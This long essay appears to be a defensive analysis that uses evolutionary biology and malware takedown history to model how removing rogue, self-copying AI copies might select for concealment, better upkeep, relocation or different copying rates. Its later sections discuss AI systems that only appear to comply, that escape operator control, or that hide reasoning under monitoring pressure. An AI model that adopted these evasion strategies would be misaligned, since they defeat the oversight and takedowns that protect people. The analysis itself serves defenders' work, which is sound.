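In *Selection for Early Reproduction Leads to Accelerated Aging and Extensive Metabolic Remodeling*, Hubert, Arnold and colleagues (2025) selected flies for early breeding without changing the death rate, and the flies evolved to age faster. This supports the link between breeding early and ageing fast, which was absent in the guppies, but it doesn't show whether heavy killing leads to early breeding.

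### Silversides, salmon and simulated prey

Selective killing can remove strong individuals as well as weak ones. In 2002 David Conover and Stephan Munch published an experiment on the Atlantic silverside, a small coastal fish. They removed 90% of every population in each generation, taking the largest fish from some populations, the smallest from others, and a random selection from the rest. After four generations, fish grew more slowly in the populations that had lost their largest members and faster in those that had lost their smallest.

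The death rate was 90% throughout, so the difference came from which silversides died. Removing the largest fish slowed growth, which does not fit a rule that heavy killing always speeds up the life cycle. This is only indirect evidence about pace, though, because the experiment measured growth and size rather than age at first breeding.

Wild sockeye salmon provide a test. They breed once, in fresh water, then deteriorate and die within weeks unless a bear catches them first. In 2007 Stephanie Carlson and colleagues compared six populations that lost different proportions of their fish to brown bears. They tagged fish to estimate how quickly each population deteriorated, and recorded whether the bears tended to kill fish in good or poor condition.

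Salmon deteriorated most slowly where bears mainly killed fish that were already badly worn. The overall proportion of fish that bears killed also mattered, but less. This pattern matches what Abrams suggested and does not fit a theory based on the death rate alone. The study covered only six populations and had no experimental control, so other differences between the streams could have contributed.

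Killing mainly worn-out individuals does not always cause longer lives to evolve. Lenart, Bienertová-Vašků and Berec (2021), in *Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects*, simulated up to 1,000 prey whose rate of ageing could evolve. Prey that aged more slowly were less fertile, and predators caught worn-out prey more easily. When predators ate almost only worn-out prey, the prey evolved to age at nearly the same rate as they did without predators, however many predators there were.

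When predators also ate more vigorous prey, the prey evolved to age faster, and more predators made this effect stronger. The predators never took newborns, so the extra deaths fell on older prey, and the result agrees with the basic age-specific theory. When Lenart and colleagues let the predators' choice of prey evolve, the effect slowly disappeared. When slower ageing did not reduce fertility, predation had no consistent effect on how ageing evolved.

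In these experiments, which individuals were killed mattered at least as much as how many. The fruit flies and the randomly killed nematodes followed the simple link, but the heat-shocked nematodes and the salmon went against it because the traits that kept them alive also slowed their decline.

### Which copies would takedowns remove first?

No one appears to have measured how a rogue copy's risk of takedown varies with its age or upkeep, so applying these results to AI is an inference. The risk might be highest during set-up, grow over time, or depend on how well the copy maintains its accounts and host machine.

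Takedowns that mainly catch new copies during set-up should favour slower copying, as identity checks would. Set-up might also endanger the parent, for example if defenders trace a payment or connection back to it. A parent could then do better by copying rarely and making many copies at once. Suppose it has a 40% chance of removal after each round of copying. Two rounds of three copies would yield 4.8 copies on average, while a single round of six would yield all six. However, some copies would start later with a single round.

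After set-up, a copy keeps producing bills, login records and network traffic. If these traces raise its risk of takedown regardless of what it does, takedowns would work like sweeps of long-running servers and favour faster copying. But if the traces come mostly from making new copies, the fastest copiers would be in the most danger, and takedowns would favour slower copying.

Upkeep could also reduce the risk of takedown. A copy might renew its credentials before they expire, pay its hosting bills on time, and repair faults before the machine's owner investigates. Neglected copies would then be easier to take down, like the worn-out salmon.

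The early and late copiers illustrate how upkeep and timing interact. Suppose the early copier still makes 4 copies at age 1, but there are now two kinds of late copier. A neglectful one puts all its savings into making 12 copies at age 2, while a careful one uses some for upkeep and makes only 10. Before takedowns, half of all copies survive to age 1, and 90% of those survive to age 2. Takedowns then remove some of the copies that wait between those ages. The table shows each type's growth factor when hosts are plentiful.

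| Waiting copies that takedowns remove | Early copier | Neglectful late copier | Careful late copier | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.12 | neglectful late |
| 20% of neglectful, 10% of careful | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.01 | neglectful late |
| 40% of neglectful, 20% of careful | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.90 | early |
| 40% of neglectful, 5% of careful | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.07 | careful late |

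When takedowns double between the second and third rows, upkeep becomes worthwhile for a copy that waits, but copying early becomes the better strategy overall. The careful copier outgrows the early one only if upkeep protects it so well that it loses less than about 11% of its waiting copies.

Good upkeep might not require slower copying. A program that renews credentials takes effort to write, but every descendant could inherit it with almost no further work. Selective takedowns might then leave lineages that last longer and copy just as quickly, much as the heat-shocked nematodes lived longer without having fewer offspring. For defenders, that would be worse than either a fast, fragile population or a slow, durable one.

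Upkeep must also be inherited before takedowns can select for it. A copy inherits its parent's instructions to pay bills on time but not its parent's faulty hard disk, so removing the copies that happened to run on bad machines would shrink the population without changing its inherited traits.

Unlike nematodes, copies can also escape much of their wear, which lies in old accounts and suspicious hosts. A copy can leave these behind by setting up a replacement elsewhere and shutting itself down. Sweeps of old accounts might therefore favour lineages that move often. Defenders could mistake the many new copies for rapid growth, even if each one only replaced another. A high risk during set-up would discourage such moves.

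### What survival records could show

To tell these cases apart, defenders would need to know when each copy started, when and why it stopped, when it made other copies, and which lineage it belonged to. They would also need to know something about its upkeep, such as whether its credentials were current. The useful measure is the daily risk of takedown among copies still running.

| Copies most at risk | What takedowns should favour | Expected sign in the records |
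|---|---|---|
| New copies, during set-up | slower copying | Daily risk drops after set-up, even among copies with equal upkeep |
| Long-running copies, whatever their upkeep | faster copying | Daily risk rises with age, even among well-kept copies |
| Neglected copies | better upkeep, with faster or slower copying | Neglected copies have a higher daily risk than well-kept copies of the same age |
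| All copies equally | no change in timing while hosts are plentiful | Daily risk is the same at every age and level of upkeep |

A graph of average takedown risk against age could be misleading. Suppose half of a group of copies are careless and face a 20% risk each day, and the other half are careful and face 2%. The average risk is 11% on the first day. After ten days most of the careless copies have gone and the average has fallen to about 4%, although no individual copy has become safer. Defenders might conclude that set-up was the dangerous stage, when the risk actually depended on how carefully each copy handled its upkeep.

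Biologists face the same problem. *Rapamycin supplementation of Drosophila melanogaster larvae results in less viable adults* reports that fruit flies with unusually small cells had a higher risk of death for at most the first 30 to 50 days of adult life. One of its two explanations is that the frailest flies had died by then. Comparing AI copies with similar upkeep, or from the same lineage, would reduce this problem.

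Records of removed copies alone would also make takedowns look more effective than they are, because the records would omit copies nobody has found, and the oldest copies could easily be the hardest to count.

The pattern can also change with the intensity of takedowns. Williams and Day warn that a population in better physical condition may still have the higher death rate if it lives in a more dangerous place. They add that few individuals grow old where the hazard is severe, so data are scarcest at the ages when wear should matter most. Survival figures from a period of light takedowns might therefore be a poor guide to survival during a crackdown, and figures from the crackdown might include too few old copies to show the effect of wear.

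An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Williams and Day proposed testing how quickly fruit flies react to a threat, then removing the slowest flies from some populations and randomly chosen flies from others. Researchers could do something similar with simple self-copying programs on a sealed network. They would remove the same number from every population, choosing the worst-maintained programs in some and random ones in the rest, and compare how early the surviving lineages copy themselves. The difference between the two groups would separate the effect of selective removal from the effect of the death rate.

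## When does removal favour hiding over fast copying?

Like upkeep, concealment is inherited and can lower a copy's risk of takedown. It covers any inherited trait that lowers the chance of being found, which biologists call crypsis when it concerns appearance. Once some lineages are harder to find than others, takedowns are no longer strictly extrinsic, and the null result no longer holds.

Suppose that without takedowns, a fast-copying lineage would grow by 50% a day and a better-hidden one by 40%, and that defenders are half as likely to find the hidden one. If the daily risks of removal are 7% and 3.5%, the fast copier still leads, growing by about 40% a day against 35%. If the risks are 20% and 10%, the fast copier grows by 20% and the hidden lineage by 26%. Concealment halves the risk in both cases, so which lineage grows faster depends on how hard the defenders search.

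### A loud lineage and a hidden one

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a hidden lineage outgrows a loud one. Let *E* be the defenders' search effort. The loud lineage grows at a rate of 1 − *E*, and the hidden one at 0.8 − 0.4*E*. These are continuous rates, like *r* in the Euler–Lotka equation, so a population shrinks when its rate is below zero. Hiding reduces a lineage's growth rate before takedowns by a fifth, but it also reduces the rate of takedowns by 60%.

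| Search effort (*E*) | Loud lineage's growth rate | Hidden lineage's growth rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | loud grows faster |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | loud grows faster |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | hidden grows faster |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | loud stops growing |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.20 | loud dies out, hidden grows |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0 | hidden stops growing |

The two lineages grow at the same rate when *E* = 1/3, because the growth lost by hiding (0.2) then equals the takedowns it prevents (0.6*E*). Above that, the hidden lineage makes up a growing share of all copies, although the loud one also keeps growing in number until *E* reaches 1.

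The range between 1 and 2 is the awkward one for defenders, because they wipe out the copies they find most easily while the hidden population grows. For a while they would find fewer copies each week and could mistake this for success.

Concealment wins only if it prevents enough takedowns to make up for slower copying. If it still reduced the copying rate by 0.2 but prevented only a tenth of the takedowns, the hidden lineage would not overtake the loud one until *E* passed 2, and by then both would be dying out. If concealment did not slow copying, the hidden lineage would win under any amount of search.

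### Drab guppies and brown lilies

Male guppies have coloured spots that females like and predators can see. *How to generate and test hypotheses about colour*, a review John Endler co-wrote, describes the males' patterns as a compromise between attracting mates and staying inconspicuous. Endler tested this in experiments he published in 1980. *Do replicates of independent guppy lineages evolve similarly* (Gotanda, Pack and colleagues, 2018) reports that he interbred guppies from 18 wild populations for several generations, then stocked artificial ponds with their descendants.

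There were ten ponds, according to a McGraw Hill textbook. Some held pike cichlids, some held killifish and some had no predator. The guppies with pike cichlids became drab, while those with killifish stayed bright and looked the same as guppies without predators. Where there was no dangerous predator, males had become more colourful within six months, only a few guppy generations.

The killifish ponds are the most interesting for the model, because killifish do kill guppies. The science writer Jonathan Weiner reports that a pike cichlid eats about three guppies an hour and a killifish about one every five hours, a fifteenfold difference. A threshold would explain why bright males stay ahead under such light killing. But killifish mostly eat young guppies, which don't yet have their adult colours, so perhaps they never selected on colour. We can't tell from the ponds which explanation is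 right.

Endler also moved drab guppies from a dangerous stream to one without the main predators, and two years later the males had become more colourful. McGraw Hill counts this as 15 generations, but at the rates in more recent work it would be only three to eight.

A partial repeat of the experiment gave less consistent results. Gotanda and colleagues put ten male and ten female guppies into each of nine large tanks without predators. Three tanks held guppies from one dangerous river, three held guppies from another, and three held a mixture. Over a year, male colour generally increased, but mainly in the black markings. Other colours increased in some tanks and not in others, and the tanks became less alike. Each tank had only 20 founders, so chance probably mattered a great deal, as did differences in female preference. Ending a search for rogue AIs might therefore bring back conspicuous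 types in some small populations and not in others.

People searching for a species can cause the same kind of change. *Fritillaria delavayi* is a small lily that grows on high, stony slopes in southwest China, and collectors dig up its bulbs for traditional medicine. A kilogram of bulbs takes more than 3,500 plants and sells for about $480. In some places the leaves are bright green, and in others grey or brown like the surrounding rock. Niu, Stevens and Sun compared eight populations in *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant* and found that leaves matched the rocks most closely where collecting was heaviest. The correlation between collecting and the difference in colour between leaves and rock was −0.836. Leaves also matched better where the bulbs were quick to dig out.

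The researchers then asked 542 people to find the plants in photographs online, and they took longer to find the better-camouflaged plants. Niu said in a University of Exeter (2020) press release that the team had expected grazing animals to be the cause but found none.

The correlation is less certain than it looks. It covers about 140 plants, but collecting varies by population, not by individual plant, and the team had trade records for only seven populations. Those records cover only six years, and the plant takes about five years to flower, so they are at best a proxy for a much longer history of collecting. However, camouflage should make plants harder to collect, which would weaken the correlation, yet the better-hidden populations still showed more harvesting. Niu and colleagues accept that they have not fully ruled out plant-eating animals as the cause. I think human collecting is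 the most likely explanation, but it is not proven.

The disadvantages of hiding may shrink over time. *Pollinator shift ensures reproductive success in a camouflaged alpine plant* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines how one population reproduces when its flowers are camouflaged too and insects can barely see them. The plants need insects, because flowers covered with mesh set no fruit. Bumblebees never visited, but flies did, probably following the scent. They made 1.18 visits per flower per hour, compared with 0.33 to 0.94 in four populations with yellow flowers. Every uncovered flower in the sample set fruit, with about as many seeds as in most of the yellow-flowered populations. This is only one population, so other local conditions could have helped.

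A rogue copy that sells services needs customers to find it, so hiding could cost it income. That cost would fall if its lineage found another source of income. In the model, cutting the cost of hiding from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the threshold from *E* = 1/3 to about 0.08, so even a very light search would favour hiding.

### When copying itself attracts attention

So far we have assumed that how fast a lineage copies itself doesn't affect how easy it is to detect. But copying may itself be what defenders notice, in which case the fastest copiers are also the easiest to find.

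Suppose that a copy makes new copies at rate *b*, and that this adds 0.5 · *E* · *b*² to its risk of takedown. The lineage grows at

*r* = *b* − 0.5 · *E* · *b*².

A small increase in *b* changes growth by 1 − *Eb* per unit of increase. This is positive when *b* is below 1/*E* and zero when *b* = 1/*E*, so the best rate is 1/*E*. Doubling the search halves this best rate.

| Search effort (*E*) | Best copying rate | Takedown rate per copy at that rate | Growth rate |
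|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third column falls as defenders search harder. If they double their effort from 1 to 2, the takedown rate for copies that still reproduce at the old rate of 1 rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and their lineage stops growing. A lineage that copies half as fast then takes over, and its takedown rate is only 0.25. So searching harder can lead to fewer takedowns per copy.

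Risks that are equal for all copies don't change the best copying rate, as in the null result, but they can determine whether the population survives. With an extra risk of 0.3 for every copy, the lineage in the last row would shrink at a rate of 0.05.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that the added hazard rises with the square of the copying rate *b*. That would be reasonable if defenders recognised a copy by connecting separate copying events, because the number of pairs to connect grows roughly as the square of the number of events. If each event carries its own fixed risk, the added hazard is proportional to *b*. Growth is then (1 − *c*)*b*, where *c* is the average number of copies that defenders remove as a result of one copying event. At *c* = 0.3, a lineage that copies once a day grows at 0.7 and one that copies twice a day grows at 1.4, so the fastest copier still grows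 fastest even though it loses the most copies.

Removal favours hiding over fast copying only when *c*, the average number of copies lost per copying event, exceeds 1. That cannot happen if copying puts only the parent at risk, because each event then adds one copy and loses at most one. For *c* to exceed 1, defenders must be able to trace one copy to others, for example through a shared payment account. If a tenth of copying events lead to a discovery, and each discovery lets defenders remove 15 copies, *c* is 1.5. Every lineage then shrinks, and those that copy most slowly shrink least.

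The hazard might also level off as copying speeds up. A security team that can investigate only 50 alerts a day removes no more copies when the alerts double. Limited staff would therefore favour fast copying over hiding, because each copy is safer during a burst of copying.

Nobody has measured which of these curves applies to rogue AI, but there is evidence that reproduction makes guppies easier to catch. Ghalambor, Reznick and Walker (2004), in *Constraints on Adaptive Evolution*, tested 80 females from two dangerous and two safe streams, using lines raised in the laboratory for two generations. They startled each fish by dropping a golf ball into the water and filmed its escape at 500 frames a second.

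Females from dangerous streams carried litters that weighed 40% more, a larger gap than the 12% difference in dry weight among wild litters. They gave birth after 25.1 days of pregnancy instead of 28.9. Their maximum acceleration was higher (67 metres per second squared, against 53) and remained higher throughout pregnancy. Early in pregnancy they also reached higher speeds and travelled further in the first 22 milliseconds, but this lead had disappeared by the end of pregnancy.

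So predation had favoured both a quick escape and a heavy litter, and the heavy litter took away some of the escape speed. The result is only just statistically significant, and Ghalambor and colleagues did not measure how many more females a predator would catch. Guppies in dangerous streams still evolved heavier litters, so the extra danger from reproducing was apparently too small to cancel the gain, as in the proportional model when *c* is below 1.

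### Timid fish

Hooks and fixed nets catch fish that come to them, so they should mostly catch active and bold fish. *Behavioural responses to human‐induced change*, a review of research on fishing, reports that anglers catch bold individuals more often in carp, brown trout and two species of bass. *Consistent Selection towards Low Activity Phenotypes* uses a simulation to predict the same for nets and long-lines, and cites rainbow trout and cod as examples. In one exception it cites, largemouth bass bred to be easy to catch were no more active than others, and their aggression seemed to matter more.

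Catching bold fish makes the next generation more timid only if boldness is inherited. *Harvest selection on Atlantic cod behavioral traits* states that fishing off southern Norway is heaviest in the shallow feeding grounds, so it could leave behind cod that stay deep and move little if that behaviour is inherited.

Selection can also act on boldness and growth separately. Klefoth, Skov and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing*, raised carp under the same conditions, then fished for them. Angling selected on boldness and juvenile growth rate independently, so it could make a population more timid, slower-growing or both.

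Some zebrafish experiments offer evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that speed and caution evolve together. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* reports that fish matured early and invested heavily in reproduction after researchers had repeatedly removed the largest members of their line. Their young were also less bold than those from a line that had lost its smallest members. *Size-selective mortality fosters ontogenetic changes in collective risk-taking behaviour in zebrafish* found that the line that had lost its small fish was bolder than a control line, while the line that had lost its large fish was about as bold as the controls. Removing the large fish therefore does not seem to have made their line more timid.

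In these experiments the researchers chose fish by size, so timidity did not directly protect the fish. Real gear is more selective, and theorists disagree about its effect. A model by Andersen and colleagues predicts that most selective fishing makes fish bolder unless it takes only very large ones. *Evolutionary effects of fishing gear on foraging behavior and life‐history traits* predicts less boldness over a wider range of conditions, because baited gear attracts the fish that search hardest for food. *Does Angling Technique Selectively Target Fishes Based on Their Behavioural Type?* found that different lures caught bass that differed in how soon they left a refuge, but not in their overall boldness.

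The fishing research is good evidence that the capture method determines which behaviour puts fish at risk, but much weaker evidence that fish have evolved to be more timid as a result.

Alarms that respond to unusual activity remove loud copies of a rogue AI faster than hidden ones, while routine inspections of every account could remove both at the same rate. At *E* = 1, the loud lineage has stopped growing and the hidden one grows at 0.40. Raising *E* to 1.5 would cut the hidden lineage's growth to 0.20 but increase its advantage over the loud one. Inspections that removed both types at an extra rate of 0.5 would instead make the hidden lineage shrink at 0.10 and leave its advantage unchanged. Real inspections would probably miss some hidden copies, which would make this difference smaller. Still, defenders who worry about selecting for concealment have a reason to put part of their effort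 into checks that do not depend on a copy drawing attention to itself.

### Fast and hidden together

Fast copying and hiding can occur together. Guppies in dangerous streams, for example, breed early and often and are also drab. Fitzpatrick, Gerberich and colleagues (2016), in *Gene flow from an adaptively divergent source causes rescue*, note that guppies from dangerous and safe streams differ in life history, behaviour, colour and body shape, and that these differences are mostly the same across rivers.

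Prey can be both drab and fast-breeding because the two traits have different drawbacks. Dull colours reduce a male's matings, while large litters make a female need more food and swim more slowly. A drab male does not have to mature later, and a drab population loses no births if its females still find mates. The causes may also differ. Predators select for dull colours by eating bright males, whereas the fast life history probably results largely from predators keeping population density low.

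Direct killing may add to this. In an experiment that Nature Today describes, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues exposed 180 guppies in each of three generations to a live pike cichlid and bred only from the survivors. Females began to reproduce earlier and had more young in their first litters.

Concealment could make faster copying worthwhile. In the model where risk rises with the square of the copying rate, suppose a lineage acquires a trait that cuts its traces to 40% of their former level and has no other direct effect on its growth. At *E* = 1, its best copying rate rises from 1 to 2.5 and its growth rate from 0.5 to 1.25. The trait must conceal the copying itself, because hiding a copy between copying events would leave the best rate unchanged.

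Takedowns are therefore most likely to force a trade-off between hiding and speed when copying exposes a lineage to detection, when that risk rises steeply with the copying rate, and when the lineage has no easy way to hide. Some malware has become stealthier under takedowns, but its authors could redesign it directly, without the intermediate stages that selection would require.

### Penalties and seeming compliance

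AI systems still under their operators' control face a related choice between changing their behaviour, appearing to change it, and leaving. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as competition between four inherited types. Humans judge each system and penalise those that seem to put their own replication first. A penalised system loses a share π of its offspring. Each judgement is wrong with probability ε, whether or not the system does put its own replication first.

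- The self-directed type spends everything on replication. Its growth factor is *m*[1 − (1 − ε)π], where *m* is the number of offspring it would have without penalties.
- The compliant type really does serve humans, which costs it a share *c* of its offspring. It also suffers when humans misjudge it, so its growth factor is *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − επ).
- The display type only appears to comply. It pays a cost *c*_D, escapes all penalties and grows by *m*(1 − *c*_D).
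- The escape type replicates outside the channels that humans control. It pays *c*_E and grows by *m*(1 − *c*_E).

In their example, *c* and ε are both 0.10, *c*_D is 0.15 and *c*_E is 0.20. The table gives each growth factor divided by *m*.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
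| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | self-directed | compliant | display |

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, the self-directed type loses less to penalties than it would by serving honestly. Above it, compliant systems lose too much to false accusations. Humans misjudge a compliant system a tenth of the time, so it loses a tenth of the penalty on average, and that loss grows as the penalty rises. The display type, which has learned to look honest, loses 0.15 however harsh the penalty is.

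The two limits are *c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε) and (*c*_min − *c*)/(ε(1 − *c*)), where *c*_min is the smaller of *c*_D and *c*_E. The range is sensitive to changes in even one number.

| Change to the example | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| Humans misjudge 5% of systems instead of 10% | anything above 0.110 |
| Humans misjudge 20% | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| Display costs 0.12 instead of 0.15 | 0.123 to 0.222 |
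| Display costs 0.11 | none |

More accurate judgement widens the range of penalties that favour compliance, and at an error rate of 5% the range has no upper limit. As pretending to comply takes less effort, the range narrows until no penalty works. Error rates and the effort of pretending probably change as AI systems improve, so a penalty that favoured compliance one year might not do so the next.

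The assumption I find hardest to accept is that humans never penalise the display type but sometimes penalise honest systems. Suppose humans penalise these pretenders as often as honest systems, 10% of the time. At a penalty of 0.9, the display type's growth factor falls from 0.850 to about 0.774, below the compliant type's 0.819, and compliance wins at any penalty above 0.123. For display to win at even one penalty level in this example, humans would have to catch it less than about 4.7% of the time, under half as often as they wrongly accuse honest systems. That could happen if pretenders specialise in passing the test, but the model assumes this without deriving it.

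Lo and Zhao cite 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues as a sign that the danger is real. When training penalised misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide it instead of giving it up. This supports the general idea that pressure can favour hiding, although training changes a single model and does not select among competing lineages. Lo and Zhao's own model also leaves out crowding and keeps each type's behaviour and costs fixed. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

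A rogue lineage corresponds to the escape type, or to what the display and self-directed types become once they run outside anyone's control. A rogue lineage that really complied would shut down or return to its operator, so the compliant type cannot win a contest between rogue lineages. Without the compliant type, the display type overtakes the self-directed type in Lo and Zhao's example at a penalty of about 0.167. The contest between loud and hidden lineages has the same form, because the disadvantage of hiding is fairly steady while the disadvantage of noise grows as defenders do more. Removing more of the copies that defenders already recognise would then not affect the display type, whose growth falls only if defenders get better at recognising it.

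## How have botnets and other malware responded to takedowns?

Malicious software (malware) is the closest existing counterpart to a population of rogue AI copies. It runs on other people's machines without permission, and companies and police have been removing it for more than twenty years. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. A botnet is a group of infected computers, called bots, that an operator controls. Some botnets spread like worms, while others grow when people open harmful emails or download the malware by mistake.

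### Why did fast worms become rarer?

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest worm anyone had seen when it appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the total number infected at more than 75,000. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had infected more machines (over 359,000), but the number infected took 37 minutes to double.

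At its initial growth rate, one copy of the Slammer worm could have become 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. In practice, growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had used up the capacity of much of the network. Because this congestion limited Slammer before anyone could have organised a takedown, the case shows how fast software can spread when defenders have no time to act, but provides no evidence of how software changes when defenders do act.

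Takedowns may have helped make such noisy spreading rarer, but there are other explanations, including profit. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how online crime has become an industry over the past two decades, with criminals selling tools and renting out services. Slammer carried nothing that could earn money, and the congestion it caused revealed it at once. A criminal who makes money from an infected computer wants to keep control of it, so the owner must not notice the infection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, people whose computers belonged to Sality, a botnet that began in 2003, typically did not know. The effects of profit and removal are hard to separate, because staying unnoticed makes a criminal more money only if the owner would otherwise clean the machine.

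Better default security is another explanation. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, which left fewer computers open to a worm like Slammer. If this mattered, noisy malware should persist on devices that still have weak protection, and it does. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had taken over more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. These botnets had made themselves conspicuous by launching record-breaking attacks. Profit, default security and policing all changed over the same years, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

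### Emotet

Emotet's operators spread it mainly by email and sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) gives figures from before and after the takedown, based on traffic across a large internet network. In 2019 the lab saw about 40,000 bots on an average day and more than 300 control servers in one month.

According to *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021), authorities in eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over at least 700 servers that controlled the Emotet botnet in January 2021. They also removed copies of the malware, which most botnet takedowns do not do, by sending the infected machines an update that uninstalled Emotet.

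Emotet returned in November 2021 after a ten-month absence, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that the new version sent no spam at first and did not seem very large. The control servers came back before the bots, whose numbers only started to climb in mid-January 2022, a year after the takedown.

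In early March 2022, Emotet still had fewer bots per day than its 2019 average of 40,000, although the number was rising. Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 different bots by then, but that was the total for the almost four months since Emotet's return. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had also found fewer harmful emails at the time of the return than when Emotet was at full strength.

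The control servers lasted 29 days on average after the return, compared with 38 in 2019. The lab had been watching the new servers for less than four months, so it could not yet have recorded any longer lifetimes, and this pulls the average down. The drop therefore may not mean that servers were being replaced faster under pressure.

In July 2022 Emotet went quiet again, apparently without a takedown. Four months later, the security firm Proofpoint was detecting hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. Emotet had also gone quiet in the summer of 2019. The length of a quiet period is therefore only a rough guide to how much damage a takedown did. The 2021 takedown clearly made Emotet smaller for a year or more, but it did not stop it permanently.

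### Lumma and Operation Endgame

The malware Lumma steals passwords and files. Its developers rent it to other criminals, who spread it. It infected nearly 395,000 Windows computers in the two months before police acted, according to *Once-hobbled Lumma Stealer is back with lures that are hard to resist* (Goodin, 2026). In May 2025, a US court order and action by Europol (the European Union's police agency) and a Japanese cybercrime centre removed about 2,300 of the web domains that Lumma's operators used to control it.

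By one measure, the takedown reduced Lumma's activity only briefly. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma targeted slightly fewer of the company's customers' accounts in May, then returned to its usual level between June and July. In the meantime, Lumma's sellers had moved away from public criminal forums. They had also come to rely less on a popular American internet company, using several other providers instead, some of them in Russia. This is the clearest case of malware becoming more discreet soon after a takedown. Because Lumma's activity recovered, the added concealment does not seem to have slowed its spread.

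By contrast, detections of Lumma by ESET, another security company, fell by 86% between the first and second halves of 2025, from over 60,000 to fewer than 9,000. The two companies have different customers and count different things, which could explain part of the gap, but timing probably explains more. Later in 2025, somebody published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members, and TrendAI's *Shifts in the Underground* describes a sharp decline in activity at the same time, as customers moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC. ESET's second-half count includes that decline, which came after the summer period covered by Trend Micro's figures.

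Lumma then recovered again. Trend Micro saw activity pick up from the week of 20 October, and *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitdefender found a surge the following February. ESET's verdict that Lumma's "glory days are most likely over" now looks premature. If the exposure did cause the sharp decline, losing customers' trust hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domains, but defenders could not use this tactic against a rogue AI with no human operators to expose.

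Operation Endgame, a series of police actions against malware that enables other crimes, has targeted several malware families more than once. The first action, in May 2024, led to four arrests and removed more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). An action in May 2025 took down DanaBot, which began as a program for stealing from bank accounts. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports that DanaBot returned in November with rebuilt control servers on an anonymity network, where they are harder to trace.

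In June 2026, investigators disrupted nearly 200 active control servers belonging to StealC, which had gained customers from Lumma, and to a related program, Amadey. The servers had no shared centre. CyberInsider reports that ESET identified 73 separate groups of StealC servers and 53 of Amadey servers, each run by an individual customer. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that police in nine countries removed another 102 StealC servers five months later. StealC's customers might have set these up after June, or investigators might have missed them in the first operation.

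Comparing StealC infections before and after June would be misleading. SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen data, recorded about 420,000 victims in the first half of 2026, but daily infections had peaked in January and were already low by May. SpyCloud attributes the fall mainly to competition from Vidar, whose developers had released a rewritten version in October 2025. Recorded Future (2026) likewise found that Vidar outperformed its competitors in 2025. Malware programs compete for a limited number of criminal customers, so a takedown of one program can leave more customers for its rivals.

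### Attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of responses to takedowns cover websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with unwanted traffic until it goes offline. This part of the criminal market does not involve self-copying software. Vu and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, were already visiting these services every week when police in several countries began to seize their domains, so the team could follow all the affected services, including those that disappeared.

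| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The last row is the closest evidence in the malware record of faster reproduction under takedowns. Nine of the services went through both rounds, and in the second they took a median of only one hour to get a site working on a new domain. Vu and colleagues think the operators were better prepared. But the total time from seizure to return was longer in May than in December, and the sample is too small for a reliable statistical test.

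The new sites appeared quickly but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though about three quarters of the first group had names that closely resembled the originals. The operators evidently wanted people to find them. A rogue AI that sold services could lose customers in the same way each time it moved.

The number of attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first round and recovered within about six weeks. The takedown may have caused only part of this fall, because the seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway, and two of the four datasets also show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The second round had no statistically significant effect in any of the datasets. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly temporary fall after the FBI seized 15 such websites in December 2018.

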